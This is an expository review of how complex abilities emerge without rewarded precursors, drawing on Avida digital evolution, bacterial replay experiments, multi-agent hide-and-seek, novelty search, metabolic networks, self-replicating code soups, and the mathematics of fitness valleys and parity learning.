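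Populations without harmful mutations ended up with significantly lower fitness than the controls, whichever method Covert used to exclude those mutations. At least one population in every such treatment still matched the best controls, so populations could reach the same fitness without harmful mutations, but they did so less often.

Excluding neutral mutations had a less consistent effect. Median fitness was lower than in the controls in all five treatments, but the difference was significant in only three. More harmful mutations served as steps in these populations. In one treatment, 424 initially harmful mutations later became beneficial in combination with others, compared with 106 in the controls. When Covert excluded both harmful and neutral mutations, leaving only immediate improvements, with or without lethal mutations, fitness was far lower than in populations that had lost only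 one kind. Harmful and neutral mutations can partly replace each other as steps, but a population limited to immediate improvements hardly adapts.

Covert then looked for the harmful mutations responsible. The lines of descent in the 50 control populations contained 22,263 mutations, and 626 of them had lowered fitness by more than 1%. Only 36 of these had become beneficial in combination with later mutations and were still present at the end. For each of the 36, Covert started 20 populations from the organism with the harmful mutation and 20 from its parent, and allowed no new harmful mutations in either group. The populations that started with the harmful mutation did significantly better in 11 of the 36 cases and significantly worse in none. In six of the 11, their final fitness was at least ten times higher because they evolved new logic functions. In the other five, they copied themselves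 more efficiently.

One of the 36 led to EQU. The harmful mutation undid a recent improvement in copying speed and lowered fitness by 9%. A neutral mutation followed, and then one that produced EQU and multiplied fitness by eight. In the replays, EQU evolved in all 20 populations that started with the harmful mutation and in none of the 20 that started from its parent. When Covert allowed harmful mutations again, 13 of 20 populations that started from the parent evolved EQU, and all 13 passed through a harmful step. Nine took the original route and four found others. So the lineage needed some harmful step to reach EQU, but not that particular one.

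Another case shows that a harmful step in a lineage's history does not prove that evolution depended on it. Two mutations together produced EQU. In the order the original lineage followed, the first mutation reduced fitness by about 4%. In the other order, the first mutation was neutral. Covert replayed evolution 50 times from the ancestor common to both routes, with all mutations allowed. The harmful order led to EQU 19 times and the neutral order 21 times, so the original lineage could easily have taken the neutral route.

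The replays show that the 11 mutations made further progress much more likely within the time tested, but not that progress was impossible without them. The replays lasted less than a tenth as long as the original runs, and in five of the 11 cases the only advantage was faster copying. Covert therefore slightly overstates the result in a blog post about the work, which describes the mutations as necessary for the populations' continued evolution.

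The benefit of harmful mutations also depends on the mutation rate. Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution*, found that much higher or lower rates reduced or eliminated it. At a low rate, selection is more likely to remove the first mutation before the second arrives, while at a high rate, new mutations may break up a useful pair soon after it forms. The benefit persisted under sexual recombination, which mixes the genomes of two parents. Barton and Zuidema had cited the lack of such mixing as one reason harmful steps could succeed in Avida, but this result suggests that they can also succeed in sexual populations.

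### Penalising a simpler function

If a harmful step can open a route to something better, changing the rewards to make the step harmless should open the same route. Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015) found an example while studying functions that share instructions in *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*. Their starting organism could perform AND and EQU, and every instruction it needed for AND was also necessary for EQU. The organisms earned a reward each time they performed EQU. In 100 populations AND had no effect on fitness, and in another 100 each use of AND carried a penalty.

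Only 47 of the penalised populations lost AND. Yet by the end, the penalised group performed EQU an average of 342.8 times per lifetime, compared with 261.2 for the unpenalised group. Ostrowski and colleagues then measured both groups' fitness without the penalty, the condition in which the unpenalised group had evolved. Even there, the organisms that had evolved under the penalty were fitter.

The mutations that removed AND help to explain this. Ostrowski and colleagues could analyse 46 of the 47 losses. All 46 raised fitness under the penalty, but 32 would have lowered it without the penalty, which would usually have prevented evolution from taking that route. There were also few routes. In 44 of the 46 populations, the loss involved one or two of the same four places in the genome. In 27, it took two mutations at once, about 12 times as often as chance would predict, probably because neither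 mutation was beneficial alone even under the penalty.

This experiment is about how EQU improved rather than how it first arose. Still, like the loss of NAND in the 2003 lineage, it suggests that a population can get stuck with a version of a precursor that works well now but blocks further progress.

### Replays in bacteria

The best-known replay experiment used *E. coli* bacteria from a long-running experiment in Lenski's laboratory, which freezes samples of its populations at regular intervals. One population unexpectedly evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a compound in its growth medium. Either a very rare mutation had occurred, or earlier "potentiating" mutations had made the ability easier to evolve. Ferguson describes how Zachary Blount and colleagues tested this in 2008 by reviving samples from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. Early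 samples never evolved citrate use, but some later ones did, so potentiating mutations had accumulated in between. In 2012, Blount's team identified specific mutations responsible through genetic sequencing and manipulation.

The counts are much smaller than those from Avida. According to Ferguson, the largest increase between neighbouring samples was from 0 of 30 replays at generation 31,500 to 4 of 30 at generation 32,000, or about 13 percentage points over 500 generations. Taken alone, this increase is weak evidence, because chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in nine even if potentiation had not changed. The case for potentiation rests on the whole history, in which successes are concentrated in the later samples. These numbers apply only to the conditions of that experiment. In Avida, the share of populations that evolved learning fell from 8% to 1.25%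 when Ferguson and Ofria made the task harder, and citrate use could also be easier or harder to evolve under other conditions.

Studies of antibiotic resistance provide stronger evidence that a single mutation can have a large effect in bacteria. Ferguson cites a 2016 study by Jochumsen and colleagues on resistance to the antibiotic colistin in the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Two mutations, in the genes *phoQ* and *pmrB*, each raised the chance of evolving resistance to a given dose from below 5% to above 70%. Those increases are as large as the biggest ones in Avida. Ferguson also describes a study by Gifford and colleagues, which found that mutations in the gene *ampR* helped *Pseudomonas* evolve resistance to the antibiotic ceftazidime quickly. The *ampR* mutations did not make the bacteria resistant by themselves, so testing only for resistance would not have shown which strains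 were likely to evolve it quickly.

### Large changes in potentiation without a change in fitness

At the most potentiating step in each of the 50 lineages, fitness did not change significantly in 28, rose in 21, often only slightly, and fell in one, by less than 1%. In 15 of the 28, the organism behaved exactly like its parent in all 100 trials. The large setback in lineage C therefore seems unusual, at least for the most potentiating step. These results only partly match Ferguson's expectation that potentiating mutations would mostly be harmful or neutral. Ferguson reasoned that a beneficial mutation would probably have spread anyway, so the earlier estimates of potentiation should already have allowed for it.

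A mutation's effect on fitness is thus a weak indicator of whether it is potentiating. Neutral mutations are common, and most do not make a later ability more likely. Ferguson looked for a sign that would identify potentiating mutations as they occurred and did not find one. Explanations such as the redundant instruction in lineage A came only after the replays had identified the step and the rest of the lineage had shown what became of it.

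Replays can measure potentiation without such an explanation and before the ability appears. They need only a saved starting point, a test for the ability and enough computing power to rerun evolution many times. The organism at step 484 of lineage A could not learn and was no fitter than its parent, but learning evolved in 92% of the replays started from it. Retraining a neural network from saved checkpoints is a similar test.

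## Abilities that arise while something else is selected

In the replay experiments, the target ability raised fitness as soon as an organism had it, even if many of the steps towards it had not been rewarded. Researchers have also studied systems in which the target ability is rewarded only because an opponent has changed, or in which selection is for something else. Most of these systems still reward the precursors, but for another use. The closest case to no reward at all is a soup of random code in which programs began to copy themselves.

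### Parasites instead of larger rewards

In the 2003 Avida experiment, harder logic functions earned larger rewards. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues made hard functions earn no more than easy ones. Their organisms lived on a single resource and could take it up by performing any of the nine functions. Every population started from an ancestor that performed only NOT. The researchers added parasites to 50 of the 100 populations. A parasite could infect any host that shared at least one function with it, and it took 80% of the host's processor time.

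EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. In the 2003 study, it evolved in 23 of 50 populations with explicit rewards, but the two rates are not directly comparable, partly because the parasite runs lasted five times as long.

A host can escape its parasites by switching to a function they lack. The first new function was nearly always NAND, which is as easy as NOT. Hosts could not keep escaping by alternating between the two, because the parasites kept their old functions while gaining new ones. Parasites often performed four or five functions and most hosts only one, so hosts needed harder functions to escape. Zaman and colleagues call this retention the parasites' "memory". To test its effect, they ran the contest between single individuals, in each round picking one mutant host that resisted the current parasite, then one mutant parasite that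 could infect that host. With no population to preserve the older functions, hosts became no more complex than those that had evolved without parasites.

So each simpler function, like EQU itself, benefited its carriers when it arose by letting them feed without being infected. Average complexity rose gradually, although an average over 50 populations would not show single-generation jumps like those seen in 2003.

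Mutations that swapped one function for another in a single step were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites, although nobody had set out to select for this. Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019), in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, found something similar in Avida when they changed the environment in cycles. Under harsh cycles, genomes accumulated switched-off remnants of functions, which are precursors that selection once rewarded but no longer does, and populations switched functions more readily. But populations under milder cycles adapted better to entirely new environments.

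### Hide-and-seek

Opponents can play the same role in training neural networks. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train two teams of simulated agents, hiders and seekers. Hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them. Seekers received the opposite reward. The arena contained boxes and ramps that agents could move and lock in place, but they received no reward for touching them. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and neither team received any reward.

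| What the agents learned | Total games played, roughly |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| Hiders lock boxes together into a shelter | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena | 110 million |
| Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter | 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

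Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Riding a box works only because the simulation lets agents push themselves along while standing on something they are holding.

In that same game, nobody rewarded tool use itself, but hiders earned reward when they used a box to block a seeker's view. Ramps were of little use to the seekers until the hiders had shelters, so each team's progress created the reward for the other team's next skill. Here again, a precursor skill was rewarded for a different use. The seekers had learned to climb ramps to get over walls, and later needed the same skill to get onto a box.

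The stages came at very uneven intervals, and the reward was a poor guide to them. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock all the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far objects moved and how many the agents locked. Shelter-building showed up clearly in these measures, but box-riding caused only a slight rise in box movement, which someone who didn't already know what to look for could easily have missed.

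The sequence also depended on the training settings. Fewer stages appeared when the arena varied less from game to game, and training did not converge with the two smallest batch sizes. The skills did not carry over well. Agents trained on hide-and-seek beat both comparison groups on only three of five new tasks in the same simulated world, and by small margins.

### Rewarding novelty alone

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed novelty search, which does not use a goal to guide the search. They had noticed that rewarding progress toward a goal can lead a search into a dead end, and they tested this by evolving neural networks to steer a robot through a maze. In the goal-directed version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the exit. In the novelty version, its score was the average distance between its finishing point and the nearest finishing points of other current robots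 and a stored set of earlier ones. This score contains no information about where the exit is. A third version chose parents at random.

| Maze | Novelty | Distance to goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tried |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about a third as many trials as goal-directed search. In the hard maze, the route to the exit first leads away from it, so aiming for the exit was no better than choosing at random.

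Novelty search failed when the outer walls were removed, because a robot could then finish somewhere new by heading in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. It can still work in a large space of behaviours. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its path instead of one, novelty search did about as well as before. Its success seems to depend on whether doing something new requires a skill that is also useful for the task. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) warns that novelty search can do badly when the space is vast or includes features unrelated to the task, and adds a conventional goal to compensate. Baker and colleagues met the same limit when they rewarded lone agents for reaching unfamiliar states. The agents moved boxes a great deal when novelty was measured only by the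 boxes' positions, and much less when it was measured by everything the agents observed.

Novelty search does not show that precursors can go unrewarded, although it is sometimes presented as progress without objectives. A robot that gets halfway through the maze earns a high score if no robot has finished there before, and the first robot to reach the exit earns one for the same reason. The experimenters also chose to measure novelty by finishing position, which is what solving the maze depends on. The result does show that rewarding progress toward a target can work worse than rewarding something else. Success can look sudden when measured by the best distance to the exit, which can stay the same for a long time while the closest robot is at a dead end and then drop, even though the explored part of the maze grows gradually.

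Search guided by goals can also succeed if there are enough of them. Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, divided a maze into regions and scored each robot separately for its progress in each one. To choose a parent, their method goes through these scores in random order and at each one keeps only the best candidates, so a robot that excels in one region can be chosen even if its total score is poor. They did the same for the knight's tour, a chess puzzle in which a knight must visit all 64 squares once. A tour that covers 63 squares may be useless as a step towards one that covers 64. With 16 or 64 separate scores, their method found longer tours than MAP-Elites, a popular algorithm that keeps the best solution of each behavioural type, and it also solved a deceptive maze sooner. They ran each method only ten times and did not compare theirs with novelty search.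 Still, the results suggest that search failed in the hard maze because it rewarded too few kinds of progress, not because it had a goal.

### What else a glucose-eater can eat

In all the systems described so far, the target ability was rewarded once it appeared. Barve and Wagner (2013), in *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*, looked for abilities that had never been selected for. A cell's metabolic network is the set of chemical reactions the cell can carry out. They considered a network viable on a carbon source, such as glucose, if, with that source as its only supply of carbon, it could make all 63 molecules that *E. coli* needs to grow. They then asked how many other carbon sources the same network was viable on.

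Barve and Wagner generated random metabolic networks rather than sampling real organisms, because nobody knows which foods the ancestors of real organisms had to live on. They began with the 1,397 reactions of *E. coli* and a list of 5,906 reactions recorded in chemistry or biology databases. At each step they added a random reaction from the list and deleted a random one from the network. They then used flux balance analysis, which calculates what a network can produce at a steady rate, to check that the network was still viable on glucose. If it wasn't, they restored the deleted reaction and tried deleting another. After 5,000 swaps, more than enough to erase the resemblance to *E. coli*, they began saving one network every 5,000 swaps until they had 500. They did this for each of 50 carbon sources, which gave them 25,000 networks.

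Of the networks that had to live on glucose, 96% could also live on at least one of the other 49 sources, and the average was 4.86 extra sources. That average was highest for networks that had to live on acetate, at 9.75, and lowest for those that had to live on deoxyadenosine, at 0.1. The extra sources also differed between networks. Together, the 500 glucose networks could use 44 of the 49 other sources, but a pair of networks shared, on average, only 32% of the sources that either one could use.

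These by-products arise because chemical pathways overlap. If a network turns glucose into another compound on the way to building a cell, it can often start from that compound directly. But there is usually more than one route. Glucose-6-phosphate is one reaction away from glucose, yet only 77% of the glucose networks could live on it, because the others processed glucose differently. Larger networks had more by-products.

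Selection rewarded some parts of these abilities, though never the abilities themselves. A network keeps the reactions it needs to use glucose, and some of these may also help it use another source. Other reactions were neutral, present only because the random walk had added them. An unrewarded ability can depend on both kinds. In a living cell, mutations would eventually destroy the genes for reactions that do nothing, just as copying errors broke the unrewarded functions in Avida. Barve and Wagner therefore also ran versions that left out reactions with no connection to others. The average for glucose rose from 4.86 to 10.5 in one version and 20.6 in another, so it depends heavily on the sampling method. They also assumed that every network could bring all 50 sources into the cell, which could make the averages too high because real cells may lack the transporters.

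Random sampling shows which abilities are available, but not how often evolution finds or uses them. So Hosseini and Wagner (2016), in *The potential for non-adaptive origins of evolutionary innovations in central carbon metabolism*, write of a system's potential for exaptation. The samples also have no timeline, but because viability is all or nothing and each step adds only one reaction, a new ability would appear in a single step. Barve and Wagner cite one laboratory example of a new ability appearing as a by-product. Strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* that had evolved to grow better on the sugar xylose could use another sugar, arabinose, equally well, although their ancestors could not use it.

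Some metabolic abilities require two new reactions at once. *Adaptive evolution of complex innovations through stepwise metabolic niche expansion* examined 538 such pairs. In 40% of them, one of the two reactions alone allowed growth in another of the 321 environments tested. If conditions changed in the right order, selection could reward that reaction for one use before the pair became useful for another. In the other 60%, neither reaction alone allowed growth in any of the environments, so the pair would probably have to evolve through a neutral step or by gaining both reactions together.

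### Programs that began to copy themselves

Avida starts from a hand-written program that can already copy itself, whereas *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with only random bytes and had no fitness function or task. Its "soup" contained 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, in a language with only ten instructions, so most bytes did nothing. In each round, or epoch, the software joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program and separated the halves again. Instructions could overwrite any part of the joined pair, including themselves.

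Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. The change was abrupt, but it would be fast whatever came before it, because programs that can copy themselves multiply exponentially. In a run that the researchers traced byte by byte, the first lasting line of copies began with a single interaction around epoch 2,354.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other, not through lucky starting bytes or random mutation. Takeovers were about as common with mutation switched off, and only 3 of 1,000 runs had one within 128 epochs, when a replicator present at the start would have had time to spread. (A soup seeded with a working replicator had a takeover 22% of the time in the same period.)

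Two years later, some of the same researchers revised this conclusion. The 2024 experiments had detected replicators only once they took over. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test that recognises a single replicator, which let the researchers separate its first appearance from its spread. In their version of the soup, the first replicator appeared after about 5 million programs on average. Drawing random programs without interaction took 29 million. When they made half the bytes working instructions, random drawing took only 450,000, and a further adjustment reduced this to 94,000. When they blocked interactions that assembled programs from pieces copied earlier, replicators still appeared but no longer took over. So a gradual build-up from smaller parts is not necessary for a replicator to appear.

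The faster random searches depended on the researchers' knowledge of which bytes were useful. Without that help, and with only 1% to 2% of bytes changing at a time, as in the soup, random mutation needed 200 to 440 million programs, or 40 to 90 times as many as the soup. Interaction therefore seems to help compared with an uninformed search that makes changes of similar size, but it isn't essential, and a single lucky draw can be enough.

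The appearance of the first replicator is the closest any of these systems comes to an ability that arises with no reward at all. Selection begins only once a replicator exists, because copying itself then acts as the reward. A replicator that comes from a single random draw has no earlier steps that could be rewarded.

This works because the replicators are short. Knierim and colleagues mention a working copy routine of only four bytes. If a replicator needed one more specific byte, random drawing would take about 256 times as long, or more than 7 billion programs instead of 29 million. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran into this limit with SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes in a modified version. Neither version produced a replicator by itself, even after billions of executions, though a hand-written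 one quickly and often took over when they added it. In a variant of the language Forth, where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over within 1,000 epochs in almost all of 1,000 runs. Programs that copied their whole length built on that single byte, which had spread because it was already a replicator, so in effect the precursor was rewarded.

Even in this kind of soup, harder abilities need useful precursors. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave each random program a polynomial to calculate. A program that got it right was more likely to meet a partner, but it still had to evolve a way to copy itself. The earliest replicators used all 32 of their bytes for copying, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. The number recovered when a more compact type, which left room for other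 code, replaced them.

Populations of programs that faced only one complex polynomial consistently failed, even when Cicala and colleagues rewarded incremental improvements. Complex solutions evolved reliably only when the researchers divided the population among 32 different polynomials, some much easier than others, and let programs occasionally pair up across the divisions. Code that had helped with an easy polynomial could then spread to programs working on a harder one. In this system, rewarding partial progress on the hard task was not enough, and the missing steps came from code that had been rewarded on other tasks.

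## Mathematical results on learning and evolving without intermediate rewards

In the soup of random code, each extra byte that had to be right made the wait for a correct random draw 256 times longer. Population geneticists have worked out comparable rules for mutation with selection, and learning theorists have done so for gradient descent. Both study how long it takes to acquire several parts that help only in combination.

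### Two mutations that are useful only together

*The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) calculates how long an asexual population of constant size N takes to acquire two particular mutations that raise fitness only in combination. The first mutation arises with probability µ per individual per generation, and the second arises with the same probability in carriers of the first. Biologists say that the population crosses a fitness plateau if the first mutation is neutral, or a fitness valley if it is harmful.

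In the neutral case, the first mutation appears in about Nµ individuals per generation, and nearly all of their lines of descent soon die out. But by chance, about one line in T lasts for T generations and grows to roughly T members. Such a line includes about T² births, each with probability µ of producing the second mutation. A line will therefore probably produce the second mutation if it lasts about 1/√µ generations, and the chance of lasting that long is about √µ. Lines that produce the second mutation thus arise at a rate of about Nµ × √µ, or Nµ^(3/2), per generation.

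If the first mutation lowers fitness by a fraction δ, its carriers die out sooner, and a line goes through only about 1/δ births on average. Its chance of producing the second mutation is then about µ/δ, and the rate is Nµ²/δ. Both formulas assume that the descendants of an individual with both mutations always take over the population, which is nearly true when the benefit is very large. For a small benefit s, the chance of taking over is only about s, and the rates fall to Nµ√(µs) and Nµ²s/δ.

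Suppose that N is 3,600, as in the 2003 Avida experiment, and µ is 0.0001, which is about how often copying in that experiment changed a given instruction into a particular other one. A new carrier of the first mutation appears about every three generations. If the mutation is neutral, one line in 100 produces the second mutation, and the average wait is about 280 generations. If the first mutation halves fitness, only one line in 5,000 does, and the average wait is about 14,000 generations, almost as long as an entire Avida run.

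Weissman and colleagues also give a formula for costs of any size. With the same N and µ, it yields these waits:

| Fitness cost of the first mutation | Average wait in generations |
|---|---|
| None | 280 |
| 0.1% | 290 |
| 1% | 450 |
| 10% | 2,800 |
| 50% | 14,000 |

A slightly harmful intermediate step works about as well as a neutral one if its fitness disadvantage is well below 2√µ, which is 2% here, because chance usually ends a lineage before selection does.

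The neutral formula holds only when the population size N is far above 1/√µ and far below 1/µ (Durrett and Moseley, 2015, *Spatial Moran Models I. Stochastic Tunneling in the Neutral Case*). In this example, those limits are 100 and 10,000. In a smaller population, the descendants of one carrier often replace everyone else before the second mutation occurs. In a larger one, successful lines start so often that they overlap.

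The waits in the table are rough because a population of 3,600 is not far below 10,000. The neutral figure also leaves out the 70 or so generations that a successful line takes to produce the second mutation. When Weissman and colleagues simulated populations with N close to 1/µ, their predictions were accurate only to about 30%. The choice of population model also matters, and *Stochastic Tunneling of Two Mutations in a Population of Cancer Cells* (Haeno, Maruvka and colleagues, 2013) cites a finding that the chance of success is twice as high in one of the two standard models as in the other. The paper also describes how Yoh Iwasa and colleagues derived the rate for neutral and harmful first mutations in 2004. The formula from Weissman and colleagues agrees closely with theirs.

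Much of this work is about cancer. A cell can function normally until it loses both copies of a tumour suppressor gene, so losing the first copy is a neutral step towards the disease. Durrett and Moseley add that Durrett and a colleague used the same mathematics in 2008 against Behe's arguments for intelligent design.

### Longer plateaus and deeper valleys

Whether the steps are neutral or harmful matters far more when the useful combination needs more than two mutations. With neutral steps, the chance that a new line succeeds falls from µ^(1/2) for two mutations to µ^(3/4) for three and µ^(7/8) for four. It falls slowly because a line that happens to grow large gets many chances at every later step. With harmful steps, each additional mutation multiplies the chance by µ/δ.

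| Mutations needed | Wait if all earlier steps are neutral | Wait if every intermediate has half the normal fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 280 generations | 14,000 generations |
| 3 | 2,800 | 69 million |
| 4 | 9,000 | 350 billion |

These figures again use N = 3,600 and µ = 0.0001. The neutral formula holds only for populations well above 1,000 for three mutations and well above 3,200 for four, so the last neutral figure is little more than a guess.

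The model behind the neutral column ignores mutations that undo earlier ones, which is reasonable for two or three mutations but not for dozens. The column is therefore not evidence that evolution could assemble almost anything by neutral steps. With 26 possible instructions, as in Avida, a correct instruction that nothing yet depends on is about 25 times as likely to change into a wrong one as a wrong one is to change into the correct one. Over a long plateau, correct instructions are lost faster than they accumulate, which fits the failure of all 50 Avida populations in which only EQU was rewarded.

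The model also includes only one route to the combination, while real organisms and programs usually have several. Suppose any of 100 different second mutations would complete the combination. If the first mutation is harmful enough, the rate rises about a hundredfold, because each short-lived line has a hundred times as many ways to succeed. If it is neutral, the rate rises only tenfold, the square root of 100. In the example above, the wait falls from 14,000 generations to about 140 for the harmful mutation and from 280 to about 28 for the neutral one. This may partly explain why harmful mutations appeared just before EQU in five of the 23 successful Avida lineages.

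Weissman and colleagues point out that a population may take a two-mutation route even when a single beneficial mutation is available. If both routes lead to the same benefit s, a first mutation on the two-step route is less likely to succeed than a directly beneficial one by a factor of √(µ/s), not µ. With a benefit of 10% and µ at 0.0001, that is about 30 times less likely instead of 10,000 times. There are also many more possible pairs of mutations than single ones. How many of those pairs are useful is unknown, so we cannot determine from the mathematics how often evolution works this way in nature.

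In *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?*, Nelson and Grishin (2019) simulated the evolution of genes for very short proteins whose fitness depended on folding into the right shape. They set the mutation rate to match that of human mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. Over the equivalent of about six million years, roughly 3% of the genes crossed a valley that would correspond to a fitness drop of about 0.6% in a human-sized mitochondrial population. Extrapolating to genes twice as long, they estimated that about 10% would cross.

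So evolving genes seem to cross valleys, but the deepest crossings produced very little that was new. In most of them, a harmful mutation replaced one amino acid and a later mutation at the same site brought back one similar to the original, leaving the population roughly where it started. Among random mutations in one set of these simulated genes, about 47% were strongly harmful, 28% nearly neutral and 0.7% beneficial, so nearly neutral mutations were about forty times as common as beneficial ones.

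### Parity

Parity is a standard example in learning theory of a task whose parts are useless until all of them are in place. Each example has d inputs, each randomly 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k of them. The network has to find out which k. With d = 100 and k = 4, there are about 3.9 million possible sets.

Someone who knows three of the four relevant inputs cannot predict the answer any better than someone who knows none, because the fourth is equally likely to make the product 1 or −1. Using three of the right inputs is therefore a precursor that earns no reward.

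Training follows a gradient averaged over many examples. Kim and Suzuki (2024) explain in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* why this average contains so little information about which input bits matter. Any two different parity functions are uncorrelated, meaning they agree on exactly half of all possible inputs. The gradient for a weight depends on how well that weight's influence on the output correlates with the right parity function. But the squares of any quantity's correlations with a set of mutually uncorrelated functions cannot add up to more than 1, so it cannot correlate strongly with many of them.

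With 3.9 million candidates, the typical correlation is therefore at most about 1 in 2,000. If 50 of the 100 inputs matter, there are about 10²⁹ candidates, and the limit is about 3 in 10¹⁵, far below the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. The computed gradient is then practically the same whichever inputs matter, so following it cannot lead to the inputs that do.

### Staircases and leaps

The difficulty comes from the lack of simpler terms, not from the product itself. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare the bare product x₁x₂x₃x₄ with a staircase function:

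x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

Both depend on the same four inputs and include the same product. But in the staircase, x₁ correlates with the answer by itself, so the gradient points clearly to it from the start. Using x₁ then helps the network find x₂, because the term x₁x₂ equals x₂ when x₁ is 1 and −x₂ when x₁ is −1. A network that ignores x₁ averages the two cases and finds no connection between x₂ and the answer, but one that already uses x₁ can treat the cases differently, which makes x₂ as easy to find as x₁ was. The network finds the third and fourth inputs in the same way.

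When the target is the product alone, the gradient favours the relevant inputs only slightly at the start. Abbe and colleagues put its correlation with the target at around d^(−3/2) for weights on relevant inputs and d^(−5/2) for the others, which is 0.001 and 0.00001 when d is 100. As a rule of thumb, detecting a signal of strength 0.001 in noisy data takes about 1/0.001² examples, or a million.

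Abbe and colleagues turn this into a general rule using a quantity they call the leap. It is the largest number of new inputs that any term of the target function introduces, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇, the terms introduce one, two and four new inputs, so the leap is 4. They conjecture that a standard network needs about d^max(k−1, 1) training steps, each using one new example, to learn a function with leap k, ignoring logarithmic factors.

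| Target function, with 100 inputs | Leap | Training steps, in order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Staircase with four or eight relevant inputs | 1 | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1 million |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈ | 4 | 1 million |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈ | 8 | 100 trillion |

Adding one intermediate term, halfway to the eight-input product, cuts the estimate from 100 trillion steps to a million, even though most of the possible intermediate terms are still missing. The number of steps depends mainly on the longest stretch without an intermediate term, because the network spends nearly all its time there. Similarly, in Avida, no particular simpler function had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve, although EQU became very unlikely once most of the rewards were removed.

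The rule is partly proved. An earlier paper by the same three researchers showed that a two-layer network can learn a staircase in about d steps, but not the bare product. In 2023 they proved the rate for certain functions of normally distributed inputs, under a modified procedure that trains one layer at a time and keeps the weights within limits. Their simulations without these modifications agree with the rule. The rule covers functions of a small, fixed number of relevant inputs, with rare exceptions where the terms' coefficients cancel the useful signals.

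The inputs in these results are also independent of one another. In ordinary text, the parts of a skill tend to occur together and many are useful on their own, so most of what a language model learns is probably closer to a staircase than to a bare product. Nobody knows how to calculate the leap of a skill such as finding software vulnerabilities.

### Hidden progress on the plateau

In one of Abbe and colleagues' simulations, a network with 300 hidden units had to learn a sum of four products, with one, five, nine and fourteen inputs. Each product contained all the inputs of the one before. The error fell in sudden drops separated by plateaus. The network learned the first term after roughly d steps, the next two after about d³ each and the last after about d⁴, as their rule predicts for terms that add one, four, four and five new inputs. All four terms earned reward as parts of the target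 function, but the larger ones still appeared abruptly.

Abbe and colleagues divide the learning of a single product into a search phase, in which the error hardly changes, and a short fitting phase, in which it falls sharply. The search is systematic rather than random, as a simplified calculation for the four-input product shows. Suppose one unit in the network starts with a weight of 0.1 on every input. Training pushes each relevant weight with a strength proportional to the product of the other three, which is 0.001 at first. The push strengthens as the weights grow, so if all four double to 0.2, it is eight times as strong.

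Growth of this kind is slow for a long time and then very fast. Ignoring noise, the weights take about three quarters of the whole search to double for the first time. By then, the unit's agreement with the correct answer, which depends on the product of all four weights, has risen sixteenfold, but only from about 0.0001 to 0.0016. Accuracy is still indistinguishable from guessing, so someone who looked only at the score would miss this progress.

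Guessing sets of four inputs at random would make no such progress, because a wrong guess rules out only one of 3.9 million sets and doesn't show whether three of its inputs were right. But the network would finish much sooner if training restarted from late in the plateau than from the beginning. In the terms of the replay experiments, its potentiation for a fixed amount of further training rises while its score stays flat.

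Looking inside the network does not always reveal this early on. Abbe and colleagues proved that, in their modified procedure, the weights have barely moved if the first layer's training stops after a small fraction of the usual time. Retraining the output layer on top of that first layer then recovers almost nothing of the target function, even with unlimited data. The relevant weights stand out only near the end of the search. Measuring individual weights could reveal the change before the score does, but this would require picking out small differences among many weights and knowing which inputs to look at.

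### Supplying the intermediate steps

If training rewards correct intermediate steps, even a parity over half the inputs becomes easy to learn. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) splits such a parity into a tree of small products. With four relevant inputs, for example, the network learns to output the product of the first two, then the product of the last two, and then the product of those results. During training it receives the correct value of every intermediate product, and the loss counts errors in each one.

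Wies and colleagues proved that a simple recurrent network (one that processes a sequence one element at a time) can learn the task in this way, with a number of training updates that grows only as a power of d. They showed that without the intermediate values, the number grows exponentially, and the network does hardly better than guessing until it has had that many updates. They also tested a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It easily learned a 32-input version with the intermediate values, but learned nothing in more than two million updates without them. It did learn some smaller versions without them, and its accuracy on those became almost perfect soon after it rose above chance.

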